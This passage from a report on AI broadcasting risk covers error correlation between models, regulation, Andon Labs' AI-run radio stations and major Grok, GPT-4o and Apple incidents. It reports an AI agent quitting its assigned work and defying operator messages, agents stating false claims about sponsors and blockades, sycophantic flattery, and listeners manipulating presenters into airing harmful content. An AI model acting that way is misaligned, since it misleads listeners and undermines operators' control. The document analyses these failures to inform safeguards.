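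Models from different companies also share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The same study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, it was 42% against 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%,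 below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

The amount of overlap depends on the models and the task. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that handle both images and text, and finds correlations of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where models judged which of two answers was better, the error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers, but 0.07 between a leading model and one whose weights are public. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 tasks, Claude's and Gemini's deviations had a correlation of only 0.12, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. A station therefore has to test whether two companies' models fail independently on its own kind of story.

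Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports an average pairwise correlation of 0.46 among 15 leading models. A standard statistical model based on that figure predicts that all 15 would be wrong on 0.11% of questions. They were all wrong on 3.3% (16 of 480), thirty times as many. Some questions are evidently hard or misleading for every model, and asking more models those questions gives false reassurance.

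For a broadcaster, the practical question is whether a second model can replace the producer who checks stories. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each model accepts a false story, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the probability of both accepting it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

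If two models each accept 10% of false stories and their errors are independent, 1% of false stories get past both, and the second model catches nine in ten of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% get past both, and the second model catches fewer than six in ten of the first one's mistakes.

Buying the second model from another company may help less than buying a better one. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights, using internal activations to read whether each model classed a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models classed as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. In the station example, the same cut in correlation reduces joint mistakes from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping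 the correlation at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate would reduce them to 2.0%.

### Reach in the EU's AI Act

Under Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act, systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach. Recitals explain a law's purpose but create no duties. The operative provision, Annex XIII, lists the criteria the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses systemic risk. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes it does once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another criterion is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

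Passing 10,000 business users does not trigger duties by itself, because the Commission weighs that number with the other criteria. A radio station counts as one business user, however many listeners it has. If the Commission classes the model as a systemic risk, its provider must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of these duties sets a confidence threshold, an autonomy level or an output rate, and they fall on the provider, which may never learn how a station uses the model.

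Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose a way to count end users. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They are concerned about bias, because a widely used model that slants its answers on politics, gender or climate change might shift each user's views only slightly but could have a large effect on society across millions of users. They think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that gradual harms like this are almost certainly happening already.

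They define reach as the number of people who directly give a model an input and get a response. For each model, a provider would report three monthly figures: registered users of its apps and websites, internet addresses of unregistered visitors, and users of its API, the interface through which other software calls the model. Users would count only after sending more than a minimum number of requests, which should be above one to exclude anyone who tries the model only once.

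The proposal has two thresholds. A provider would have to report once its models together passed the first, plausibly in the thousands of users. Röttger and colleagues expect this to cover hundreds of providers. Regulators would then add up each model's users across providers and treat its reach as relevant to systemic risk if the total passed a much higher threshold, probably in the millions. Nobody can set either threshold well yet, because few providers publish usage figures and even fewer publish them for the EU alone. Röttger and colleagues therefore suggest collecting reports for several months before setting them.

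They acknowledge several objections. One API customer may run an app with a million users, so API figures alone can be far too low, and the proposal also needs the app's operator to report. They also note that someone who uses the same model through two services would be counted twice, but expect this to matter little. A reach criterion would place duties on widely used models of modest ability, which might distract regulators from the most capable ones. Some governments regard bias as a social or political issue rather than a technical safety issue, and the regulator would need staff who understand both kinds of risk.

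### Listeners whom the count leaves out

The definition excludes people who only encounter a model's output, such as readers of an article it wrote. That also excludes a broadcaster's listeners, so each of Andon's radio stations would have added at most one user to its model's total, however many people tuned in. On X, the definition counts the person who tags Grok but not the people who read the reply.

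Röttger and colleagues exclude these people because otherwise nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and the count would be useless to a regulator. That is a sound reason to leave them out of each model's count, since no provider can trace its output through thousands of customers' websites, but a weaker reason to ignore them altogether. The researchers worry about gradual changes in what people believe, and a listener can absorb a slanted answer as easily as the person who asked for it. A station also knows its audience far better than the model's provider does. A law on broadcast errors could count each broadcaster's audience and keep the direct-user count for models.

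### Platforms and search engines in the EU

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, a platform's monthly users already include anyone exposed to information on it, whether or not they post. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" when it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess systemic risks every year, and also before it launches a feature likely to affect those risks critically. It must reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

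Grok's public replies fall under these duties because they appear on X, which the Commission designated in 2023. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok.

A standalone chatbot fits the Act less easily, because the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, and a chatbot answers each user privately. The Commission can more readily treat a chatbot's web search as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to the end of September 2025, well above the Act's threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. An AI radio station that transmits only its own programmes is neither a platform nor a search engine, so these rules would not cover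 it even if it had 50 million listeners.

The Act lets very large platforms choose how to reduce risk. X could cap Grok's posts per hour or hold replies for human review once they spread, but the Act specifies neither measure.

### Thresholds in China and California

China regulates online services partly by their power to influence the public. Rules from 2018 cover services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", such as forums, public accounts and live streams. A provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches such a service, and again if a large rise in users greatly changes the service's influence. The rules don't specify how large the rise must be. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply the same test to chatbots and other public services, and also require the provider to register its algorithm with the authorities.

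Other Chinese rules do set user thresholds. Under regulations in force since January 2025, a platform with 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly users can count as large, and large platforms must publish a yearly report on how they protect personal information. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for AI companions. The draft would require a security assessment when a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It would also require a person to take over the conversation if a user expressed a clear intention to commit suicide. This second requirement would directly limit the AI's autonomy, but it would apply to services of any size.

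California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must offer a free detection tool and mark the images, video and audio that the systems produce. A listener could learn from the mark that a voice is synthetic, but the Act does not limit what the voice can be used to say or how often.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 comes closest to regulating the settings that matter for a broadcaster. To pass a security assessment, a provider must test its model on at least 1,000 sampled questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. This resembles a confidence threshold, but it applies to the model's average performance rather than to each message, and "acceptable" mainly means free of banned or discriminatory content, not true. The model may also refuse no more than 5% of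 a set of questions that it ought to answer. These percentages are the same for every provider, but the number of people who monitor a service's output must match the scale of the service. The standard doesn't specify a ratio or require those people to approve anything before the public sees it.

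## Four radio stations run by AI models

None of these laws requires anyone to find out how an AI broadcaster behaves when it runs for months without an editor. Andon Labs, the startup behind the four small stations mentioned earlier, has been trying to find out since December 2025. It first reported its results on 13 May in *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026).

### One prompt and four models

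Claude ran Thinking Frequencies, GPT ran OpenAIR, Gemini ran Backlink Broadcast, and Grok ran Grok and Roll Radio. Each agent started with $20, enough to buy a few songs. They all received the same prompt, with instructions to develop a radio personality and turn a profit, and a note that, as far as the agent knew, it would broadcast forever.

The agents could buy music, plan a schedule, keep songs and speech queued day and night, search the web for news, answer listeners, check audience figures and look for sponsors. For the first months they worked in a simple loop of picking a song, queuing it, writing some commentary and checking X. Each pass required more speech from the model, even when there was nothing new to talk about. The business results were poor. Gemini got the only sponsorship deal, $45 from a startup for a month of advertising. Andon partly blamed the loop and moved all four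 stations to the software that runs its AI-managed shop and café, which lets an agent send emails and manage longer tasks.

Nobody reviewed the scripts, but Andon intervened in other ways, mainly by changing the models. Gemini's station ran on Gemini 3 Pro from 10 to 17 December, on Gemini 3 Flash until 28 April, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 30 April. Claude's station ran on Haiku 4.5, a small model, during the winter episodes described below, and on the larger Opus 4.7 from April. Grok's station switched to Grok 4.3 in May, and GPT's was using GPT-5.5 by the middle of that month.

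The stations failed in four ways that call for different safeguards: they repeated themselves, drifted in content, read out text unfit for air, and fell silent.

### Repetition

Gemini 3 Flash first used the phrase "Stay in the manifest" on 6 January, three weeks after it went on air. By 10 January it was using the phrase 80 times a day, and by 14 January 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes. By February all its commentary followed one template, with the same paragraph structure, sign-off, and jargon such as "structural recalibration". Only the programme name changed, rotating through eight titles according to the time of day. The Decoder reports that 99% of broadcasts followed this pattern for 84 days, which is consistent with a start on 3 February and the model's last day on 28 April.

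Grok repeated itself more crudely. For a time it announced about every three minutes that the weather was 56 degrees with clear skies. In May, after the change to Grok 4.3, the station got stuck on one sentence introducing Miles Davis's "All Blues", reading it over and over in slightly different voices. One listener, who guessed that about ten people were tuned in, reported this on the forum Hacker News, and another found it still going five hours later. If each reading took six seconds and the same ten people listened throughout, that is 600 readings an hour and about 30,000 exposures in five hours.

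A rate limit of three spoken items an hour would have contained the "All Blues" loop by cutting 600 readings to three, although those three would still have been the same useless sentence. The limit would have helped much less with Gemini, which was talking at a normal pace for a music station. At its peak, it used the catchphrase between nine and ten times an hour, roughly once every two songs.

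Catching Gemini's fault requires counting repeated wording. The catchphrase would have broken a limit of three uses an hour on 10 January, four days after it first appeared. But the station's name would also have broken it, and presenters repeat that on purpose, so the rule would need exceptions.

It also matters how much speech the count covers. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and talk at the same time, and finds that they break down into repetition, silence or gibberish. To find when repetition starts, it scores each 32-word stretch of speech by the share of its four-word sequences that are repeats. Two stretches in a row that score at least 0.30 count as a collapse. Grok's 15-word sentence about Miles Davis, repeated without a break, would score about 0.48. "Stay in the manifest" is four words long, but with six minutes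 between uses, hardly any 32-word stretch would contain it twice. A detector for that kind of repetition has to look back over hours of speech.

The catchphrases persisted at first after Andon replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the new model inherited them through the conversation history. Models of this kind have no memory of earlier broadcasts, so the software sends them a record of previous messages each time they have to write a new one. That record stayed in place when Andon changed models, and the new model used months of its predecessor's sign-offs as examples of how to talk. An operator who replaces a model to fix a fault therefore also has to trim the history, and may lose track of what the station has promised its sponsors by doing so.

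### Drift in content

In its first days, Gemini was arguably the best presenter of the four. It introduced "Here Comes the Sun" by telling listeners that George Harrison wrote it in Eric Clapton's garden while skipping a meeting. After 96 hours, it had moved on to historical disasters. It described the Bhola cyclone of 1970, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, then immediately played "Timber" by Pitbull and Kesha, quoting the line about something going down. Its reasoning log shows that it chose the song for the pun.

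Neither a rate limit nor a confidence threshold would have stopped that item, because it was one message among many and its facts were broadly right. A person reading the script would have stopped it, and a second program reading the reasoning log might have.

Claude drifted into politics. In January it focused on the killing of a woman by immigration agents in Minneapolis. It named the victim, condemned the White House, spent the rest of its money on protest songs, and introduced Katy Perry's "Roar" as a song about refusing to be silent. The day before a large strike in the city, it told federal agents that they still had time to refuse orders. Andon also counted Claude's use of capitals for emphasis, as in "REAL" and "CONFIRMED", which rose from 20 in the days after the shooting to 1,390 by mid-February. Listeners can't hear capitals, but a program that scanned the scripts could have detected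 the change in style without judging the politics.

Almost nobody was listening at the time. On a national station, the crowd effects described earlier would call for a higher threshold unless the cause was just, and an operator may not want a model to decide whether it was. Andon thinks the choice of cause was "probably arbitrary" and that a different news cycle would have made Claude just as zealous about something else. Andon is guessing, since it ran Claude through only one winter's news.

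GPT hardly drifted. It wrote slow, literary links, one of them addressed to "the office stairwell window", according to *Andon labs ai radio companies* (2026), and it often mentioned a song's producer and year of release. It named real political figures or bodies 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. A breaker set at 50 political names a day would have halted the other three stations but never GPT's, though it would also halt any station that covered an election properly.

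The Decoder also reports that GPT's vocabulary was more varied than the others', with distinct words making up 35% of its total words. But this ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so a presenter who says less tends to score higher.

### Text that was unfit for air

Grok often failed to separate its working notes from its script. LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, got into the broadcasts. One segment consisted entirely of the word "post". In another, Grok told listeners that it had added notes to its UFO comedy hour, and it read out the programme block's ID number. Some items were barely coherent, such as "Jab juggernaut! Song: Dylan Lonesome. Yes. Text."

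These faults are easy for a program to catch, but a rate limit would almost never catch them because they occur in single messages. A filter could reject scripts that contain typesetting code, have only one word, or mention internal ID numbers. It would have more trouble with fluent notes, such as a sentence in which the model plans what to play next. A leaked block number is harmless, but anything else in the agent's working text could be broadcast the same way. At a station that takes messages from the public, that text could include a listener's name or address.

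### Silence

After the switch to Grok 4.3, by contrast, only about 3% of the 5,404 messages the model generated, or roughly 160, contained any speech. Andon made the switch in May and published its account on May 13, so the model averaged at least a dozen spoken messages a day. Andon reported that these sounded more human than anything Grok had broadcast before.

A rate limit can't detect silence because it only sets a maximum. The station would also need a minimum, and the right minimum depends on the station's purpose. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* treats two consecutive minutes with fewer than three words in each as prolonged silence. That threshold suits a conversation, but on a music station nearly every song would count as prolonged silence. A dozen spoken links a day may be plenty between jazz records, but the same station would be failing badly if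 its model produced no speech for two hours when it had a chlorine warning to read.

On 4 March, after sixteen hours of broadcasting with no response, Claude explained on air why it was stopping. It said that the system was "designed to keep me performing", that no audience needed the programme, and that listeners should help immigration-justice organisations instead. It then signed off. Andon had set up automatic messages encouraging the agent to continue if it tried to stop, but Claude treated them as orders from an authority and grew more defiant. According to The Decoder, the station has apparently been more stable since it switched to Opus 4.7.

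Claude was largely right about the audience. With no listeners, there is no benefit to continuing and no harm in stopping. But an operator can't let a model make that decision alone if the station might one day have to carry a warning. The encouraging messages also created a practical difficulty because they entered the same stream of text that the model was reacting to. A separate program that played music whenever the agent stopped would have kept the station on air without anyone having to argue with the model.

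### When listeners arrived

The stations had almost no listeners until Andon publicised them in May. Thousands of people then tuned in, and Andon gave the agents telephone lines. Shimabukuro reports the figures from Andon's update of 7 July. The average audiences here are the listening hours divided by the 54 days from the public launch on 14 May to that update.

| Station | Listening hours | Average audience at any moment | Revenue |
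|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies (Claude) | 11,200 | 8.6 | $2,662 |
| Backlink Broadcast (Gemini) | 9,700 | 7.5 | $1,948 |
| OpenAIR (GPT) | 4,300 | 3.3 | $586 |
| Grok and Roll Radio (Grok) | 2,400 | 1.9 | $505 |

Claude had become a warm host who greeted particular listeners. GPT had the cleanest record but engaged with listeners less and came third. With audiences this small, a few devoted fans could have decided the order. Still, an agent that is told to turn a profit and can see its own listening figures has little reason to copy GPT.

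Some of the new listeners tried to manipulate the presenters. Somebody paid Grok one dollar, and Grok treated the payer as a major sponsor and mentioned the name 131 times. Listeners persuaded Gemini to change languages and once to play a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologised. A cap on mentions per sponsor would have solved the first problem. Playing the song even once was harmful, so only a check before it aired would have helped.

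As these incidents illustrate, when the public can phone the presenter, the probability that a message is right depends on how many people are listening. The earlier arithmetic left this out. Suppose one listener in a thousand tries to get something disgraceful on air. With ten listeners there is a 1% chance that anyone tries, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. A station that takes requests therefore has good reason to lower the agent's autonomy as its audience grows, at least for anything a caller can trigger.

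Grok's station eventually deteriorated so far that Andon paused it, in effect using a kill switch.

### One run of each model

A Hacker News commenter objected that with only one run per model, the differences between stations could be random noise. The objection is sound because each message becomes part of the input for the next, so an accidental phrase in the first week can shape what a station broadcasts in the third month. Gemini's obsession with its manifest may be typical of Gemini 3 Flash, or it may appear in only one run in fifty. Running several copies of each model side by side would show which, but Andon has not reported doing that.

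The trial also can't show whether the agents behaved differently because more people were listening. The closest available comparison is between the periods before and after an audience arrived in May, but Andon also changed models, replaced the software loop and added telephones within a few weeks of that arrival. Nobody ran two stations side by side with the same model and tools but different audience sizes. The audiences were also too small for crowd effects to appear.

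How long the faults lasted on these stations does not show how long they would last elsewhere. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson, posting as lukaspetersson in the thread *We let AIs run radio stations*, explained that the purpose was to evaluate the models, not to build the best stations. Andon knew about the "All Blues" loop and left it alone, whereas a commercial station would presumably have taken the presenter off the air within the hour. Gemini's template likewise lasted 84 days more because Andon let it continue than because it was hard to notice.

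Nearly all the evidence comes from Andon, which chose the excerpts and did the counting. Petersson acknowledged that publicity was part of the motive, and strange broadcasts attract more publicity than dull ones. Listeners independently confirmed some of the faults, including the "All Blues" loop. None of the counts measures how often a station told its listeners something false, though there were clear examples. Grok claimed to have deals with "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors" that did not exist. Gemini blamed a corporate blockade for its failed song purchases, but its account was short of money. The trial is therefore much more informative about autonomy and output rate than about where to set a confidence threshold.

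### A supervised day in Switzerland

Couleur 3, a music and comedy station owned by Switzerland's French-language public broadcaster, tried AI presenters under human supervision. On 27 April 2023, from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m., clones of its presenters' voices read AI-written scripts between songs that were partly AI-made. The staff had spent two months learning the tools and a third month checking that everything would work. In the Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station*, the station's head, Antoine Multone, recalls being afraid that the system would put fake news on air, so people read every text beforehand. Multone found the voices amazing but the jokes unfunny. The station told its listeners about the experiment at noon, and some asked for the humans back.

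Multone mentions none of the faults that Andon's stations developed. The people who read everything in advance may have prevented them, but thirteen hours is also too short a test, since Gemini took four days to reach the cyclone and almost four weeks to reach the manifest. Such review is far harder for a station that broadcasts nonstop and reacts to the news.

However, much of what went wrong at Andon could have been caught without advance approval. Anyone who read one day of Gemini's scripts in February would have seen the template, and anyone who checked Claude's scripts weekly would have seen where they were heading. A station could have an editor sample the previous day's output to catch such slow faults, and require advance approval only for callers' requests and for news that could send people into the streets.

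## Faults that reached many people at once

Andon's stations averaged fewer than ten listeners each. Between December 2024 and January 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Apple had faults in systems with audiences thousands or millions of times larger.

### Grok and South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed the prompt, or standing instructions, of the public Grok account on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, when people asked it about baseball or video games. Newsday (2025) reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got the same answer.

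People outside the company noticed the fault first. One was the New York Times journalist Aric Toler, according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. Since the fix came on Wednesday, the fault lasted less than 21 hours.

xAI explained itself late on Thursday. It said that the change had bypassed its code review, and it promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to set up a "24/7 monitoring team", as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes it. In February an xAI engineer had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. X users were the first to spot that change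 too, according to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*. A colleague can read a one-line edit in a few minutes, at the same cost for any audience, so by the earlier arithmetic the check was well worth making.

Golbeck noticed that Grok made nearly identical points whatever people asked. A program that counted how often a subject came up in unrelated threads would probably have caught this early. But it would have missed Grok's scepticism about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, which xAI blamed on the same edit.

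### Sixteen hours in July

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code behind the Grok account, and the update brought back instructions the company had retired. The next day Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI traced the behaviour to three instructions by removing lines and testing the results. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces all three. One encouraged Grok to offend people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. So when a thread already contained hate speech, Grok added more. Its own replies presumably became part of the context for the next ones, much as Gemini's old sign-offs had led it to keep repeating its catchphrases on the radio.

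The replies also attracted many people who wanted more of them. One user's post encouraging Grok had 24,600 views in a screenshot published by Gizmodo (2025), while a typical Grok reply that autumn had 20 views.

xAI says it observed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot once the update had been live for 16 hours, which would be about 3 p.m. Pacific time. Public posting therefore continued for at least three hours after the company knew. Its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), mentions "being made aware of the content", which suggests that outsiders found the fault before the monitoring team did.

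The halt covered only the public account. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that users could still talk to Grok privately. PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) reports that for a time the account could reply with images but not text. Halting only the public account was sensible, since a bad private answer reaches one person, while the public replies were prompting more like them.

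Afterwards xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. The reforms it had promised in May covered edits to the prompt, but this fault came in through code, where a reviewer of prompt edits might never have seen it. Even a reviewer who read the lines might not have foreseen their effect. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their prompts. If so, an operator has to run a new prompt on real threads to learn what it does.

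### Millions of edited photographs

In December 2025 xAI let Grok edit images on X. Anyone could tag Grok under a photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. Users were soon asking it to undress women and children. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, or about 20,000 an hour. This was fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

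Conger and colleagues at the New York Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify images of women and the other to classify those as sexual or not. People then checked a selection. The team conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. That share of 4.6 million images is about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The estimate is higher partly because the CCDH also counted men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its figure of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample. Sampling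 error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The researcher Genevieve Oh watched the account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The other two estimates work out at about 8,000 and 11,000 an hour, which is fairly close for three different methods. Oh's finding that 85% of the images were sexualised is harder to reconcile with the other figures. It implies a total of under 8,000 images an hour, so either that day was quiet or Oh's collection missed many harmless images.

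None of these methods could establish whether the people in the images had consented, though many plainly had not. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had used Grok to cut her boyfriend out of a photograph and put her in a bikini, then in dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X and never got an answer. The number of views is a poor measure of harm to someone in her position, because a picture seen by only twenty people can still hurt her if one of them is a classmate.

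On 8 January, X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users, which cut the volume sharply. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that X restricted the feature further on 14 January. X also announced that day that nobody could ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The Grok app and website still made such images in private. Treating private output differently from public posts made more sense in July than in January, because a user can save a private image and post it anywhere.

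The restrictions did not fully solve the problem. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised edits of real people made at a user's request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. The share falls to 2.94% if we exclude 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

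The true rate may be higher, because the validation figures imply that the model missed about one case in the 100 conversations it had passed as harmless. If it missed 1% of all the conversations it passed, there would be some 470 more cases and the rate would be about 4%. The share has clearly fallen a long way since January, but the exact drop is unknown because the January estimates counted sexualised images of every kind, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled.

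They also found that nine of the 839 users involved accounted for a fifth of the remaining cases. A cap on each user's image requests might therefore do more good now than in January, when users across the whole platform were taking part.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied with aphorisms celebrating hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

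OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers because people sometimes prefer them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

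The update had gone through several checks before release. Automated tests of its behaviour looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

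The A/B test was a staged release, and it failed because it measured approval. Testing on a small group can reveal a fault only if someone checks for the right thing, and here the users' ratings had helped cause the fault.

By Sunday, OpenAI saw from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the old model. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). A quick partial fix followed by a slow complete one seems a good way to handle a fault that is too large to fix at once.

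About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so at least 71 million must have used it on an average day. Nobody has published how many of them received a sycophantic answer or acted on one.

OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each launch, let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which seems right given its 500 million users.

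### False headlines on iPhones

In December 2024, an Apple feature that used AI to condense the BBC's alerts sent some iPhone owners a notification, with the BBC's logo, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had not reported that he had. Other summaries said that the darts player Luke Littler had won a final he had yet to play, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

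The BBC complained in December and got no reply until January, when Apple promised an update to make the AI's role clearer. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025) reports that critics thought this inadequate and that a bad summary of Washington Post stories followed. On 16 January Apple announced it would switch off summaries for news and entertainment apps. A software developer's blog (Willison, 2024) had noted the Mangione error on 14 December, so the feature kept running for at least 33 days after the fault was public.

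Apple had no quick way to stop its AI news summaries after they produced a series of false headlines. As Willison understands it, each phone wrote its own summaries with a small model stored on the device. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reports that Apple pulled the feature in a test version of its software for developers, with a release to everyone else to follow. Writing the summaries on each phone also made errors hard to find, since the BBC could see the alert it had sent but not what appeared on people's phones.

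The summaries returned in iOS 26, this time with a choice at setup, a red warning that they may change a headline's meaning, and a way to report mistakes, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Reporters Without Borders had wanted Apple to wait until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No human newsroom meets that standard, but the threshold for a summary should be very high, because it saves the reader only a few seconds and could falsely report a death.

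### The incidents compared

The table's estimate for Grok's text replies uses the rate and audience that Mei and colleagues measured in autumn 2025, about 8,500 English replies an hour with an average of 147 views each. Over the 16 hours of the July fault, that makes about 20 million views. This total includes all of Grok's English replies during the fault, an unknown share of which were harmless. Deletions would lower the figure, and crowds of people provoking Grok would raise it. The image estimate assumes the same average of 147 views for each of 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images.

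| | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Grok images, from December 2025 | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Apple, from December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Unreviewed prompt edit | Code update that restored old instructions | New editing tool, then Musk's posts | New mix of training rewards | New summary feature |
| Audience | X users | X users | X users | 500 million weekly users | Owners of the latest iPhones who used the feature |
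| Output rate | About 8,500 replies an hour | About 8,500 replies an hour | About 20,000 images an hour | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who noticed | X users, a journalist | Probably outsiders, then xAI | Victims, researchers, journalists | Some testers before launch, then users and OpenAI | BBC, journalists |
| Time to first stop | Under 21 hours | 16 hours | 9 days from the surge | About 3 days | At least 33 days |
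| What stopped | The faulty instruction | Public text replies | Free use of the public image tool | Much of the flattery, then the model | News and entertainment summaries |
| Changes afterwards | Published prompts, stricter review, monitoring | Old code removed, new prompt published | Ban on revealing edits of real people | Sycophancy tests, power to block launches | Choice at setup, warning, error reports |
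| Exposure before stop | Up to 26 million views | Up to about 20 million views | Roughly 260 to 440 million views | At least 71 million users a day | Unknown |

### Audience, speed, detection and release

Halving any term of exposure before stop halves the total, so the arithmetic can't identify one term as the cause. It is more useful to ask what each operator could have changed and what each change would have required.

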